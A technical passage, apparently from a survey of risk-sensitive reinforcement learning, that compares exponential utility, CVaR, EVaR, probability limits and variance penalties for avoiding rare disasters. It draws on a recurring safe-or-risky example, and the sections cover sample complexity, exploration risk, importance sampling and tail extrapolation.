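Raising the cap from 100 to 1,000 changes the average by 5% and the entropic value by a factor of 27. The entropic value therefore depends mostly on the designer's guess about the largest possible loss, and data are usually scarcest in that part of the distribution. The κ rule depends much less on the cap in this example, but it gives a finite value only if the average is finite. For an uncapped loss with an index of 0.6 or 0.7, as in the estimates for nuclear accidents and cyber losses, the average and the κ rule both give minus infinity, like the entropic value.

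## Learning about disasters that seldom or never appear in the data

A break-even probability is useful only to an agent that knows how likely the disaster is. A learning agent has to estimate that likelihood from experience, which often contains no examples of a rare disaster.

### What a sample leaves out

An event with probability p has a (1 − p)ⁿ chance of never appearing in n independent draws. A 1-in-10,000 event has an 82% chance of never appearing in 2,000 draws, and it takes about 30,000 draws to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. If the event doesn't appear in n draws, we can rule out only probabilities above about 3/n with 95% confidence.

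The more a criterion protects against rare disasters, the more evidence the agent needs before it can take a risk. In the safe-or-risky example, a risk-neutral agent needs about 270 uneventful tries of the risky action to be 95% confident that the probability of reaching the bad state is below its threshold of 1 in 90. The agent with κ = 0.9 needs about 5,100 tries, and the exponential agent with β = 0.1 needs about 560,000. If the bad state is worth −200 instead of −100, the exponential agent needs about 12 billion.

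An agent that estimates probabilities by counting will gamble before it has this evidence. After 2,000 tries without a disaster, its estimate is zero, so it gambles at any β. It does so even if the true probability is 1 in 10,000, which is 19 times the threshold at β = 0.1.

### Estimates that are too optimistic

The next table shows what happens when an agent estimates the value of losing 100 with probability 1 in 10,000 from 2,000 draws.

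| Losses in the sample | Chance of such a sample | Average | Value at κ = 0.9 | Entropic value at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 82% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 16% | −0.05 | −0.94 | −24.9 |
| 2 | 1.6% | −0.10 | −1.87 | −31.4 |
| Mean of all estimates | | −0.01 | −0.19 | −4.6 |
| True value | | −0.01 | −0.19 | −11.6 |

No sample gives an entropic value close to the true one. The estimate is usually 0, and a single loss moves it to −24.9, more than twice as bad as the true value. The mean estimate is also too high, the same upward bias that small batches cause during learning. The other two criteria have almost no bias here, though their estimates are also zero in 82% of samples.

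The bias can arise without a single disastrous event. *Mitigating optimistic bias in entropic risk estimation and optimization* (Sadana, Delage and Georghiou, 2024) simulates an insurer that sets the lowest premium it can accept, which under exponential utility is the certainty equivalent of the loss. Losses followed a gamma distribution with a mean of 2.4, so the correct premium is 2.4 for a risk-neutral insurer and 3.27 at β = 2. Over 10,000 repetitions, the more risk-averse insurers set their premiums significantly too low, even with 500 past losses to learn from. Extreme losses are rare, but the exponential magnifies them so much that the average of the exponentiated losses converges slowly, and at β = 2 their variance is barely finite.

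A standard way to correct a biased estimate is the bootstrap, which draws new samples from the original one and measures how the estimate changes. It doesn't work well here because no resample can contain a worse loss than the worst in the original sample. Sadana and colleagues instead fit a smooth distribution to the data, with one component for the tail, and draw the new samples from that. In their insurance simulations, this made premiums higher and more accurate and reduced the insurer's risk on new data. The correction assumes that the fitted tail resembles the real one, and a sample of 2,000 zeros has no tail to fit.

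### How many observations the nested objective needs

Sample complexity is the number of observations that an algorithm needs to come within a stated error with a stated probability. Mortensen and Talebi (2026), in *On the Sample Complexity of Discounted Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents*, bound it for a whole family of nested objectives. To value a gamble X, the agent sets aside a sure amount η and scores the rest with a utility function u. It chooses η to make

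η + E[u(X − η)]

as large as possible. With u(x) = (1 − e^(−βx))/β, the result is the entropic value. Other choices of u give a mean-variance criterion or the average of the worst outcomes.

The bound assumes a simulator that returns a random next state for any state and action. Let S and A be the numbers of states and actions, H the effective horizon 1/(1 − γ), and ε the permitted error in the Q-values. With rewards between 0 and 1, the algorithm needs no more than

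32 × S × A × (γ × H × u(−H) / ε)² × a logarithmic factor

observations. It uses them to estimate the transition probabilities and then plans as if the estimates were correct. The term u(−H) is the utility of losing the largest possible return. For exponential utility its size is (e^(βH) − 1)/β, so the bound grows exponentially with twice β times the effective horizon.

In the safe-or-risky example, rewards run from −10 to 1. Rescaling them to between 0 and 1 divides them by 11, so a β of 0.1 becomes 1.1, and βH is 11. The bound then requires about 9 × 10¹⁶ observations to learn all four Q-values to within 1 unit of the original reward with 95% probability. The bound in *Recursive Entropic Risk Optimization in Discounted MDPs* (Mortensen and Talebi, 2025), an earlier analysis for exponential utility alone, is about 10¹⁵. As β goes to zero, the same formula gives about 40 million.

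Mortensen and Talebi also prove a lower bound for high accuracy. For every algorithm, there is some problem on which it needs a number of observations proportional to S × A × e^(βH)/(βε)². *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Recursive Entropic Risk Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrami, Mortensen and Talebi, October 2026) showed that the original algorithm needs fewer observations than its first analysis suggested. The new upper bound grows with e^(βH) instead of its square, which matches the exponential part of the lower bound. In the example, this reduces the leading term by a factor of about 60,000, before constants. The upper and lower bounds still differ by a power of the effective horizon.

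These results apply to the hardest problem of a given size, and the safe-or-risky example is much easier. If the probability of disaster is 0.01 and the agent already knows the value of each state, about 30,500 tries are enough to estimate the risky action's value to within 1 with 95% confidence. Estimating the ordinary average takes about 300.

The example also shows why the number of tries needed grows exponentially. A loss L with probability p contributes p × e^(βL) to the average score, and the value is hardest to estimate when this contribution is about 1. At β = 0.1, the hardest probability is about 1 in 22,000, and the agent needs 1.7 million tries. At β = 0.2, it is about 1 in 485 million, and the agent needs 9.4 billion tries. A larger β makes rarer disasters matter, and the agent can only measure their probability by observing them.

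### Why no algorithm can learn the worst case

Mortensen and Talebi also identify the objectives in this family that an agent can't learn reliably. If the utility function reaches minus infinity at some finite loss, no number of observations is enough for every problem, unless the utility function reduces to the ordinary average. The worst-case criterion is one of these objectives, because its utility is zero for every gain and minus infinity for every loss.

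The proof compares two problems. In both, the agent starts in one state and then moves permanently to either a good state or a bad state. The good state gives a reward of 1 at every step, and the bad state gives 0. In the safe problem, the agent always reaches the good state. In the dangerous problem, it reaches the good state with probability p and the bad state otherwise. If γ is 0.9, the starting state's value under the worst-case criterion is 9 in the safe problem and 0 in the dangerous one, no matter how close p is to 1.

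If an algorithm makes N observations in the dangerous problem, all of them show the good state with probability pᴺ, and the data then look exactly like data from the safe problem. An algorithm that is reliable in the safe problem must usually output 9 from such data, which is wrong in the dangerous problem. For any fixed N, if p is close enough to 1, this error is almost as likely as the correct output in the safe problem. With a disaster probability of one in a million, even 2.3 million observations are too few to guarantee a 95% success rate in both problems.

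Choosing a policy is no easier, because if one of two actions has a tiny risk and the other has none, the agent may see only successes from both and be unable to tell which one is risky. Mortensen and Talebi note that the argument also applies to static objectives.

An agent can learn the worst case if the designer assumes a minimum probability for every possible next state. If that minimum is 1 in 10,000, then 30,000 observations of an action will reveal any particular possible next state with at least 95% probability. Du and colleagues' difficulty in deciding when a worst-case learner has seen enough therefore comes from the worst-case criterion, and a better algorithm wouldn't remove it.

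Exponential utility avoids the impossibility result because it gives little weight to sufficiently rare disasters. At β = 0.1, overlooking a one-in-a-million chance of losing 100 overstates the entropic value by only 0.22, but overstates the worst-case value by 100. A criterion that rules out any chance of disaster, as Neuneier and Mihatsch originally wanted, can't have a guarantee based on data alone.

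### Exploration can cause the disaster

A simulator can produce any number of disasters harmlessly, but an agent that learns in the real world has to cause a disaster to observe one. Under most theories of exploration, the agent should also try whatever it knows least about.

Fei, Yang and colleagues (2020) gave the first regret bounds for exponential utility in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning: Near-Optimal Risk-Sample Tradeoff in Regret*. For episodes of H steps with rewards between 0 and 1, their upper bound contained a factor exponential in βH², which their 2021 paper removed. They also showed that if an algorithm's regret grows only with the square root of time, that regret must include a factor of about e^(βH/2).

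Their two earlier algorithms, like the 2021 one, add a bonus for seldom-tried actions. The bonus is proportional to (e^(βH) − 1)/β, so it grows as the agent becomes more risk-averse. With H = 10, this factor is 10 for a nearly risk-neutral agent and about 22,000 for an agent with β = 1. Because the bonus shrinks with the square root of the number of visits, the more risk-averse agent needs almost 5 million times as many visits to reduce it to the same size. A strongly risk-averse agent therefore spends much longer testing uncertain actions.

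This is reasonable when each episode starts afresh, but dangerous if the disaster is permanent. In the safe-or-risky example, the 30,500 tries needed at a disaster probability of 0.01 include about 300 falls, and the 1.7 million tries needed in the hardest case include about 78. A single agent that cannot recover from a fall would see only one, and could not use what it learned.

Collecting uneventful tries is no safer. If the true probability is 1 in 187,000, an agent that tries to collect 560,000 of them has a 95% chance of falling before it finishes. An agent that never tries the action avoids this risk but never finds out whether the action is harmless, and may give up a return of almost 10 unnecessarily. The information has to come from elsewhere, such as past records, a simulator or the designer's prior knowledge.

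### Learning from stored records

*Provably Efficient Offline Discounted Reinforcement Learning under Recursive Entropic Risk* (Bahrami and colleagues, November 2026) studies an agent that learns only from a fixed set of records. The algorithm estimates the transition probabilities from the records, then subtracts a penalty from the value of each action. The penalty is largest for actions that never appear in the data, where it equals the highest possible return. It works as the opposite of an exploration bonus, steering the agent away from unfamiliar actions.

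The penalty also allows for rare events that the records may have missed, but it shrinks only with a lot of data. In the safe-or-risky example with β = 0.1 and a permitted failure probability of 5%, an action needs about 1.4 million records before its penalty falls below the maximum. If both actions have fewer records than that, the algorithm gives them the same value and has no basis for choosing between them.

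The number of records that Bahrami and colleagues' guarantee requires depends on how well the data cover the states and actions that the best policy would visit. Their lower bound shows that, in this setting too, the number must grow exponentially with β times the effective horizon. Their upper bound also requires the best policy to have a positive probability of reaching every state. The best policy in the example avoids disaster by never entering the bad state, so the bound is infinite and the guarantee fails unless some runs start there. Bahrami and colleagues leave the task of removing this condition to future work.

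### Making disasters common in a simulator

When a simulator is available, the designer can use importance sampling, which raises the probability of a rare event and corrects for the change afterwards. Each outcome gets a weight equal to its true probability divided by its probability in the simulation.

Suppose the simulator produces the loss half of the time in the gamble that loses 100 with probability 1 in 10,000. Each loss then has a weight of 0.0002, and each harmless outcome 1.9998. With 2,000 draws, the estimated entropic value at β = 0.1 is −11.6, with a standard error of 0.08. Ordinary sampling with the same number of draws usually gave 0.

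The best sampling probabilities are the reweighted ones from the dual formula for exponential utility. In this example, they produce the loss 69% of the time. Every draw then contributes the same amount to the estimate, so there is no sampling error. Calculating these probabilities requires knowing the quantity being estimated, which limits their practical use, but algorithms can approach them gradually. *Scalable Safety-Critical Policy Evaluation with Accelerated Rare Event Sampling* (2021) treats the probability of a rare event as the value of a policy, and changes the simulator's transition probabilities so that runs reach the event more often.

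*FIRE* (2022) applies importance sampling to Q-learning for a network of servers that host services for nearby users. The agent decides where to place each service and its backup copy. If servers fail at their natural rate during training, the agent may learn to skip backups to save storage. The simulator therefore makes failures more frequent, and the learning updates are corrected for the higher rate. The trained policy then runs on servers that fail at the natural rate.

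The method removes sampling error, but it depends on the probability that the designer assigns to the disaster. If the designer assigns 1 in 100,000 when the true probability is 1 in 10,000, the estimate settles at −2.0 instead of −11.6, and further simulation does not correct it. The method also covers only disasters that someone has included in the simulator.

Long runs create another difficulty because a run's weight is the product of the weights at each step. If the weights of two runs differ by a factor of 2 at each of 50 steps, their products differ by a factor of about 10¹⁵, and the run with the smaller weight adds almost nothing to the average. *Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations via Upstream Adaptive Sampling* (2022) points out that limiting the weight at each step doesn't limit the product. The paper smooths the weights so that the sampler can keep learning where failures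 occur. Smoothed weights don't fully correct for the oversampling, so a final probability estimate still needs the original weights.

### Searching for failures

A designer who doesn't know where the failures are can train a second agent to look for them. In *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation* (2022), this adversary controls the disturbances a system encounters and receives a high reward when they lead to a failure. Importance weights then turn the failures it finds into an estimate of how often they would occur naturally. The approach works better when the adversary has more influence over what happens next.

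In the safe-or-risky example, an adversary that controls the transitions finds the fall immediately, whether its probability is 1 in 100 or 1 in a billion. This is much better than waiting for the fall to happen, but finding it only shows that it is possible. To learn how much the fall matters, the designer again needs a model of how probable each disturbance is.

If the designer trains the main agent on these failures without reweighting them, the agent learns to expect them at the adversary's rate. If the adversary always causes the fall, the risky action appears to return −89 every time, and the agent behaves like a worst-case agent. A search that finds no failures is also weak evidence of safety, because the adversary may not have searched well enough and can't find a danger that the simulator leaves out.

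### Extrapolating from smaller losses

Extreme value theory uses moderately large losses to estimate the probability of very large ones. It relies on the fact that, for a wide class of distributions, the amounts by which losses exceed a high threshold approximately follow a generalised Pareto distribution. This distribution has a scale parameter and a shape parameter, ξ. A positive ξ means the tail follows a power law, and a larger ξ means a heavier tail.

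Davar and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning with extreme-value-theory-based policy gradients*, used this result to train policies that reduce the average of the worst outcomes. Let h be the threshold, m the average excess over it and d the standard deviation of the excesses. Let s be the fraction of losses above the threshold divided by the smaller fraction that the designer cares about. The estimated average of the worst outcomes is

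h + m × [1 + (s^ξ − 1)/ξ], with ξ = ½ × (1 − (m/d)²)

When ξ is zero, the bracket becomes 1 + ln s.

Suppose 100 of 2,000 runs lose more than 10, with an average excess of 5, and the designer wants the average loss in the worst 1 in 10,000 runs. The sample probably contains no such run. The formula gives 46 if the standard deviation of the excesses is 5, but 67 if it is 6. A sample of 100 excesses from the same process could easily have either standard deviation, so the extrapolation is informative but imprecise.

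In several simulations, including one of hedging financial options, Davar and colleagues found that their method could outperform the usual estimates, especially when extreme losses were scarce. But the method had to re-evaluate the objective for every policy parameter, which ruled out large neural networks. In *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning*, Pérez Mendoza and Godin (2026) removed this restriction by calculating all the gradients at once. Their neural networks hedged much like conventionally trained ones in normal markets and lost less in extreme scenarios, at every training sample size tested.

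The threshold must be high enough for the theory to apply without leaving too few losses to fit. Pérez Mendoza and Godin choose it with a series of statistical tests, though they stress that passing doesn't prove that the tail has the assumed shape. If no threshold passes, the algorithm goes back to the ordinary sample estimate, with all its weaknesses.

The formula for ξ always gives a value below ½, because it relies on a finite variance. The tail indices that Chen and Wang report for earthquakes, wildfires, nuclear accidents and cyber losses correspond to ξ between about 0.67 and 1.7. For such losses, the formula would underestimate how heavy the tail is, however much data the designer collected.

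Sadana and colleagues note that extreme value methods don't apply directly to the entropic measure, and any positive ξ gives a power-law tail, whose entropic value is minus infinity.

The most important assumption is that small and large losses come from the same process. This is plausible for market movements or floods, but in the safe-or-risky example the agent either falls or doesn't, so there are no smaller losses to extrapolate from.

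### Risk aversion about the model itself

The remaining approach represents ignorance explicitly. *Epistemic Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (Eriksson and Dimitrakakis, 2020) starts with a set of possible models of the environment and a probability for each. It calculates a policy's average return under each model, applies exponential utility to these averages, and then averages the results over the models. The agent is therefore averse to uncertainty about which model is right ("epistemic" risk) but neutral towards randomness within each model. Eriksson and Dimitrakakis argue that this suits reinforcement learning because most of the uncertainty comes from a lack of information, particularly in nearly deterministic systems such as autonomous driving.

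The tests used a chain of states, in which the agent could slip back to the start before reaching the best reward, and a problem of deciding when to stop. On the chain, all the methods found the same behaviour when the agent stayed in a single environment, but only the new method found a good risk-averse policy when each episode took place in a different, unidentified environment. The tests didn't include rare disasters.

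The safe-or-risky example shows that the method protects against uncertainty about the model, but not against known risks. An agent can gamble once and then play safe, for a return of 1 or −89. If there is a 1% chance that the risky action always leads to the bad state and a 99% chance that it never does, the gamble's value under the method is −43.1 at β = 0.1, and the agent refuses. If the agent instead knows that the action leads to the bad state 1% of the time, the method uses the average return of 0.1, and the agent accepts. Ordinary exponential utility, applied to actual returns and averaged over both models and chance, gives −43.1 in both cases, so an agent that should avoid known risks as well as unknown ones needs the ordinary version.

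Both versions need prior probabilities, which have the most influence when data are scarce. A common prior treats every probability of disaster as equally likely, which amounts to adding one imaginary fall and one imaginary uneventful try to the record. After 2,000 uneventful tries, the estimated probability of a fall is then 1 in 2,002, and the exponential agent with β = 0.1 plays safe. If the designer instead adds only a hundredth of an imaginary fall, the estimate is about 1 in 200,000, just below the agent's threshold of 1 in 187,000, and it gambles. The data and β are the same in both cases, so the decision depends on the designer's prior belief about an event that nobody has seen.

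## Limiting the probability of disaster directly, and other tail criteria

The criteria discussed so far are all based on a policy's returns. Geibel and Wysotzki (2005), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*, argue that this can be the wrong quantity. In a chemical plant, the return is the plant's yield, and they think it inappropriate for the same number to also account for an explosion that could kill people. They focus instead on the chance of entering an error state, such as excessive pressure, which the spread of returns may not reflect. They found that a policy that heads for the error states as fast as possible can have no more variance in its returns than one that heads for the goal.

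Geibel and Wysotzki let the designer set a limit on the probability that the agent enters an error state. The agent then looks for the highest average return among the policies that stay within that limit. A large penalty would also deter the agent from error states, but the designer wouldn't know how likely an error still was.

### The probability of error as a second value

An agent can learn the probability of an error in the same way as it learns a return. Suppose that entering an error state costs 1 and ends the run, and that nothing else has a cost. Without discounting, the total cost of a run is 1 if it ends in an error and 0 otherwise, so its average is the probability of an error. The agent keeps a second table, R, next to its Q-values, and updates it after every step with cost c:

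R(s, a) ← R(s, a) + α × ( c + R(s′, a′) − R(s, a) )

Here a′ is the action that the agent currently prefers in the next state. It prefers the action with the highest value of

w × Q(s, a) − R(s, a)

where w is a weight of at least 0. At w = 0 the agent minimises the probability of an error, which shows whether any policy can meet the limit. The algorithm then raises w in small steps and relearns both tables each time, until the probability of an error exceeds the limit. The designer chooses the limit and never has to choose w.

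If both tables use the same discount factor, the method amounts to ordinary learning with a penalty of 1/w for entering an error state, and it converges for each fixed w if that factor is below 1. But designers usually want to discount returns and not the probability of an error, and the estimates can then oscillate. Discounting both prevents this but understates the danger. In the safe-or-risky example, an agent that always gambles has a discounted risk of 8.3%, although it falls with probability 1. Geibel and Wysotzki therefore suggest learning with the discounted risk and checking the undiscounted risk against the limit.

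### Tests on a grid and a tank

The first test was a 6-by-6 grid with error squares along two edges and two goals worth 1 each, one of them close to the error squares. Each move went astray with probability 0.21. The chance of entering an error square was limited to 13% from any starting square. The policy with the highest average return scored 0.46 but exceeded the limit from two squares. The policy with the lowest risk scored 0.442. The algorithm stopped at w = 0.64 with a policy between these two that stayed within the limit from every square. Every policy on this grid had the same worst case, so the worst-case criterion would have ranked them equally.

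The second test used a tank that feeds a distillation column. Over 16 steps with random inflows, the agent had to keep the outflow close to 0.8 and the tank level between 0.25 and 0.75. The table shows the total squared deviation from the ideal outflow, where lower is better, for the agent and for an earlier optimisation method by Li and colleagues. That method relies on linear dynamics and normally distributed inflows.

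| Controller | 20% chance of violation allowed | 10% allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | 0.0123 | 0.0484 |
| Learned, fixed schedule of outflows | 0.0104 | 0.0622 |
| Learned, reacts to the tank level | 0.0076 | 0.020 |

The last controller did best, but it had information that the others lacked. Which of the two fixed schedules did better depended on the limit. In a harder version with limits on the concentrations of two substances, the agent could not get the probability of violation below 6.2%.

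Geibel and Wysotzki also tried the κ rule on the tank, and changing κ had little effect. The reward measured only the deviation of the outflow. A constant outflow of 0.8 gives zero deviation whatever happens to the tank, so the κ rule had no disappointments to weight. This shows that a return-based method does not account for dangers missing from the reward, but it is not a fair test of the κ rule as a designer would use it, with a penalty for violations.

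### A 5% limit in the safe-or-risky example

Suppose the designer treats falling into the bad state as an error and allows a 5% chance of it. An agent that gambles with any fixed positive probability at each step will eventually fall, so an agent that has to use the same rule at every step can stay within the limit only by never gambling.

An agent that counts its steps can do better. It can gamble five times and then stop, with a 4.9% chance of a fall and an average return of 0.402, or 44% of the return from endless gambling. This policy is also optimal under the weighted objective for w between about 0.153 and 0.169, if the state includes the step count. But the agent has to remember that it has used up its allowed risk. If it recalculated with a fresh 5% limit after five gambles without a fall, it would gamble five more times, and so on until it fell.

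A limit on the probability of disaster solves two problems that exponential utility does not. First, small risks accumulate. If each gamble has a 1 in 200,000 chance of disaster, a limit of 1% on the whole run stops the agent after 2,010 gambles, whereas the exponential agent with β = 0.1 never stops. Second, the reward may omit the loss from a fall, but an agent with a probability limit still counts the fall as an error.

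However, the agent is risk-neutral as long as it stays within its limit. The limit treats a bad state worth −100 and one worth −10,000 alike, so severity affects the agent's choices only through the average return. A designer can set separate limits for different kinds of disaster, but has to identify those kinds in advance.

### How constrained methods perform now

*Kernel-Based Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) poses the same problem for neural networks, with a limit on the probability of reaching an unsafe state within a fixed number of steps. Many practical methods limit the average total cost instead, because it is the sum of the average costs at each step, unlike the probability that the total exceeds a threshold. Lu and Yi (2026), in *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates*, warn that a limit on the average may fail to control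 rare runs with very high costs.

Lu and Yi avoid this difficulty by adding the remaining cost allowance to the state. The probability of exceeding the allowance then satisfies its own Bellman equation. Their algorithm solves this equation using the most pessimistic transition probabilities compatible with the data, and accepts only policies for which the resulting probability is within the permitted limit.

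They tested it on a simulated power grid with a battery, where the total overload of the lines was allowed to exceed a threshold with a probability of at most 15%. With 5,000 observations of each action in each state, it chose the best permitted policy in all 60 trials. Using a limit on average cost strict enough to guarantee the same 15% required far more data and gave a slightly lower return. That method produced no policy with 10,000 observations or fewer, and with a million its average return was 4.455, against 4.464 for the best permitted policy.

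A limit for rare disasters would have to be far below 15%, though. The amount of data Lu and Yi's guarantee requires grows with the inverse square of the safety margin, which is the gap between the permitted probability and the probability under a comparison policy. If the limit is one in a million, the margin can be at most one in a million, so the inverse-square factor alone is at least 10¹².

Training a neural network directly on a probability limit is also hard, because the agent observes only whether a whole run stayed safe. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, found that this signal tended to stall training. They instead limited the average number of unsafe steps per run, in a smoothed and discounted form. Without discounting, meeting this limit guarantees meeting the original one, because every failed run has at least one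 unsafe step.

The replacement can be much stricter than the original limit. In the safe-or-risky example with 100 steps, gambling once at the start has a 1% chance of causing 99 unsafe steps. The average is 0.99 unsafe steps, so the replacement with a 5% limit would forbid even that single gamble, although its 1% risk is within the original limit.

In simulation, Mestres and colleagues trained a humanoid robot to squat without dropping its base below 0.4 metres. Their method had fewer violations than two established constrained algorithms, and it earned more reward than one and about as much as the other. An ordinary algorithm with a well-chosen penalty did about as well, but the right penalty varied from task to task, and the researchers saw no clear way to choose it beforehand. The learned policies also worked on a real humanoid and a small drone, which avoided approaching obstacles. Several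 assumptions behind the method's guarantees did not hold in these experiments.

Other constrained algorithms have been less reliable. *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that most of the algorithms it tested on simulated robots had trouble finding a consistently safe policy, because their training loss oscillated near the limit. The paper's own algorithm stayed within the limit most reliably, but earned slightly lower rewards. Violations were common enough in these tasks for the agents to learn from them, so the results provide little evidence about disasters that never occur in training.

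### The average of the worst outcomes

Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the average of the worst fraction f of outcomes. At f = 100% it is the ordinary mean, and as f shrinks to zero it approaches the worst case. It can also be written as

CVaR(X) = max over c of { c − (1/f) × E[max(c − X, 0)] }

where the best c is the boundary of the worst fraction. CVaR is easy to interpret and does not depend on the unit of reward.

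For a loss of L with probability p, the value is −L if f is at most p, and −pL/f otherwise. With the 1% chance of losing 100, the worst 1% of outcomes are all losses, so the value at f = 1% is −100. Only a fifth of the worst 5% are losses, so the value at f = 5% is −20. If the probability of the loss is one in a million, the worst 5% is almost entirely harmless outcomes, and the value is −0.002. CVaR multiplies the probability of a disaster by at most 1/f, just as the κ rule multiplies its odds by a fixed factor.

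In the safe-or-risky example, an agent will gamble once and then play safe if the probability of a fall is below f/90. At f = 5% this threshold is 1 in 1,800, close to the κ rule's threshold at κ = 0.9. For the agent to refuse a one-in-a-million risk, the fraction f must be as low as 0.009%, so that only 90 runs in every million count towards the objective.

This makes CVaR wasteful to learn. The usual policy-gradient methods discard every run outside the worst fraction. In *Return Capping*, Mead, Costen and colleagues (2025) point out that the discarded runs include the best ones, which could have shown the agent how to succeed. They keep all the runs and cap the high returns. This works because, for a fixed c, maximising the expression above is the same as maximising the average of the returns capped at c. In standard risk-averse benchmarks, capping did better than the best existing methods.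 It makes better use of the available runs, but it doesn't help the agent learn about disasters that occur in none of them.

Extrapolating the tail from moderate losses partly makes up for the scarcity of extreme ones. Pérez Mendoza and Godin trained hedging policies on the worst 0.1% of losses, only 50 of 50,000 simulated price paths. In their main experiment, they tested the policies on 3,000 paths drawn from the most extreme 0.1% of market outcomes. Extrapolation reduced the average hedging loss from 17.49 to 10.03 and the largest from 114 to 84. For the nested version of CVaR, *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Iterated CVaR Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model* (Deng, Khan and Zou, 2025) gives an upper bound on the number of observations needed that grows with 1/f², where f is the tail fraction.

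### Entropic value at risk

Entropic value at risk, or EVaR, also takes a fraction f, but builds on exponential utility. It subtracts a charge from the entropic value and then chooses the most favourable β:

EVaR(X) = max over β of { ρ[β](X) − (1/β) × ln(1/f) }

*On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (2023) explains that entropic value at risk (EVaR) ranges from the worst outcome at f = 0 to the mean at f = 1. EVaR is the coherent risk measure that Föllmer and Knispel studied, with relative entropy limited to ln(1/f).

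Because the formula optimises over β, the unit of reward no longer matters. For the 1% chance of losing 100, the best β at f = 5% is 0.058 and the value is −76.8. If the loss doubles to 200, the best β halves and the value doubles.

For the same f, EVaR is never above CVaR. The difference is enormous when a disaster is rare:

| Fraction f | CVaR, 1% chance of losing 100 | EVaR, 1% chance | CVaR, one-in-a-million chance | EVaR, one-in-a-million chance |
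|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −2 | −27.7 | −0.0002 | −6.8 |
| 10% | −10 | −64.1 | −0.001 | −20.3 |
| 5% | −20 | −76.8 | −0.002 | −25.8 |
| 1% | −100 | −100 | −0.01 | −38.1 |

At f = 5%, making the loss 10,000 times rarer divides its CVaR by 10,000 but its EVaR by only 3. An EVaR agent is therefore almost a worst-case agent even at this moderate-sounding level. In the safe-or-risky example, it would gamble only if the probability of a fall were below 1 in 10¹¹⁹. For a threshold of one in a million, the designer would have to set f to about 91%.

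EVaR can be computed using exponential utility. *RASR* solves the entropic planning problem for a range of β values, subtracts the corresponding penalty from each result and keeps the best. With discounting, the resulting policy changes over time, as it does under the static exponential objective. *Risk-averse Total-reward MDPs with ERM and EVaR* shows that the entropic measure and EVaR each have an optimal policy that uses the same rule at every step when there is no discounting and the task is sure to end.

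### Variance penalties

The oldest way to account for spread is to subtract λ times the variance from the mean. *Risk-Averse Optimization of Total Rewards in Markovian Models Using Deviation Measures* (Baier, Piribauer and Starke, 2024) describes a serious fault in this approach, which is that once an agent has collected a lot of reward, its best policy is to collect as little more as possible.

An extra unit of reward in an outcome with probability p raises the mean by p and the variance by about 2p times the outcome's distance above the mean. If that distance is more than 1/(2λ), the extra unit lowers the score. At λ = 0.05, an agent more than 10 above its average would score higher by discarding extra reward.

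Baier and colleagues prove that counting only deviations below the mean doesn't fix this. Extra reward in good runs raises the mean, so the bad runs fall further below it. Penalising the average absolute deviation avoids the fault, but only if the penalty's weight is at most one half. At a weight of one half, the 1% chance of losing 100 has a value of −1.99, so the penalty only about doubles the average loss. Baier and colleagues also consider a penalty on outcomes below a fixed threshold, which avoids the fault.

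### A limit on the worst case

Coraluppi and Marcus (1998), in *Risk-Sensitive, Minimax, and Mixed Risk-Neutral/Minimax Control of Markov Decision Processes*, propose minimising the average cost subject to a limit on the worst possible cost. In the safe-or-risky example, suppose the return may never fall below −20. The agent then has to take the safe action for 15 steps, until discounting has shrunk the worst outcome enough to meet the limit, and takes the risky action at every step after that. It has to wait those 15 steps however unlikely a fall is. The agent also has to keep track of its accumulated cost, which makes the policy more complicated than one for exponential utility.

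They motivate the method with an example in which exponential utility chooses an action that is worse than another on both the average and the worst case:

| Action | Possible costs | Average | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 or 2, equally likely | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 1.01 with probability 98%, 0.01 or 2.01 with probability 1% each | 1.01 | 2.01 |
| 3 | 1.02 for certain | 1.02 | 1.02 |

With a risk parameter of 0.1, exponential utility picks action 2, although action 1 has a lower average cost and a lower worst cost. But action 1 costs 2 half of the time, while action 2 costs about 2 only once in a hundred times. Many people would accept an extra cost of 0.01 to make the high cost that much rarer. The example is therefore at least as much an argument against judging actions only by their average and worst case as it is against exponential utility.

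### How the criteria compare

| Criterion | Severity of a disaster | Rarity of a disaster | Consistency over time | Ease of learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability limit | Matters only through the average | Counts in full against the limit | Agent must track its remaining allowance | Sparse signal |
| CVaR | Proportional | Probability multiplied by at most 1/f | Plans can reverse | Few runs are informative |
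| EVaR | Very strong relative to the possible gain | Weight fades slowly | Plans can reverse | Needs a series of exponential problems |
| Variance penalty | Quadratic | Proportional to probability when rare | Plans can reverse | May reward throwing gains away |
| κ rule | Proportional | Odds multiplied by a fixed factor | Consistent, but depends on the time step | Simple update, slow at high κ |
| Exponential utility | Exponential | Outweighed if the loss is large enough | Consistent if β follows its schedule | Unstable numbers, very large data needs |

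The clearest advantage of exponential utility is consistency over time. *RASR* notes that the entropic measure is the only convex risk measure based purely on the distribution of outcomes that gives the same value whether an agent evaluates a gamble all at once or in stages.

Suppose a loss of 100 requires two accidents in a row, each with probability 0.1, and that after the first accident the agent can buy full protection for 50. Before either accident, the CVaR at f = 5% is −50 for planning to buy and −20 for planning not to, so the agent plans not to buy. After the first accident, the CVaR is −50 for buying and −100 for not buying, so the agent buys after all. At β = 0.1, the exponential agent prefers to buy both before and after the first accident. Applying CVaR separately at each stage removes the reversal, but the advance value of not buying becomes −100 instead of −20, and the agent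 no longer maximises the average of its worst 5% of outcomes.

Exponential utility is also the only one of these criteria that responds strongly to severity and is unaffected by unrelated risks. EVaR penalises noise less than the others do. With settings that make the agent refuse a one-in-a-million chance of a fall in the safe-or-risky example, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 20 lowers a policy's value by 8.6 under EVaR, 24 under exponential utility and 80 under CVaR. But if the agent faces that noise whatever it does, EVaR uses a much smaller β, because a large one would magnify the noise, and the agent accepts a single gamble with a probability of disaster of up to about 1 in 250. Under exponential utility, the threshold stays at one in a million.

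## Exponential objectives in training language models

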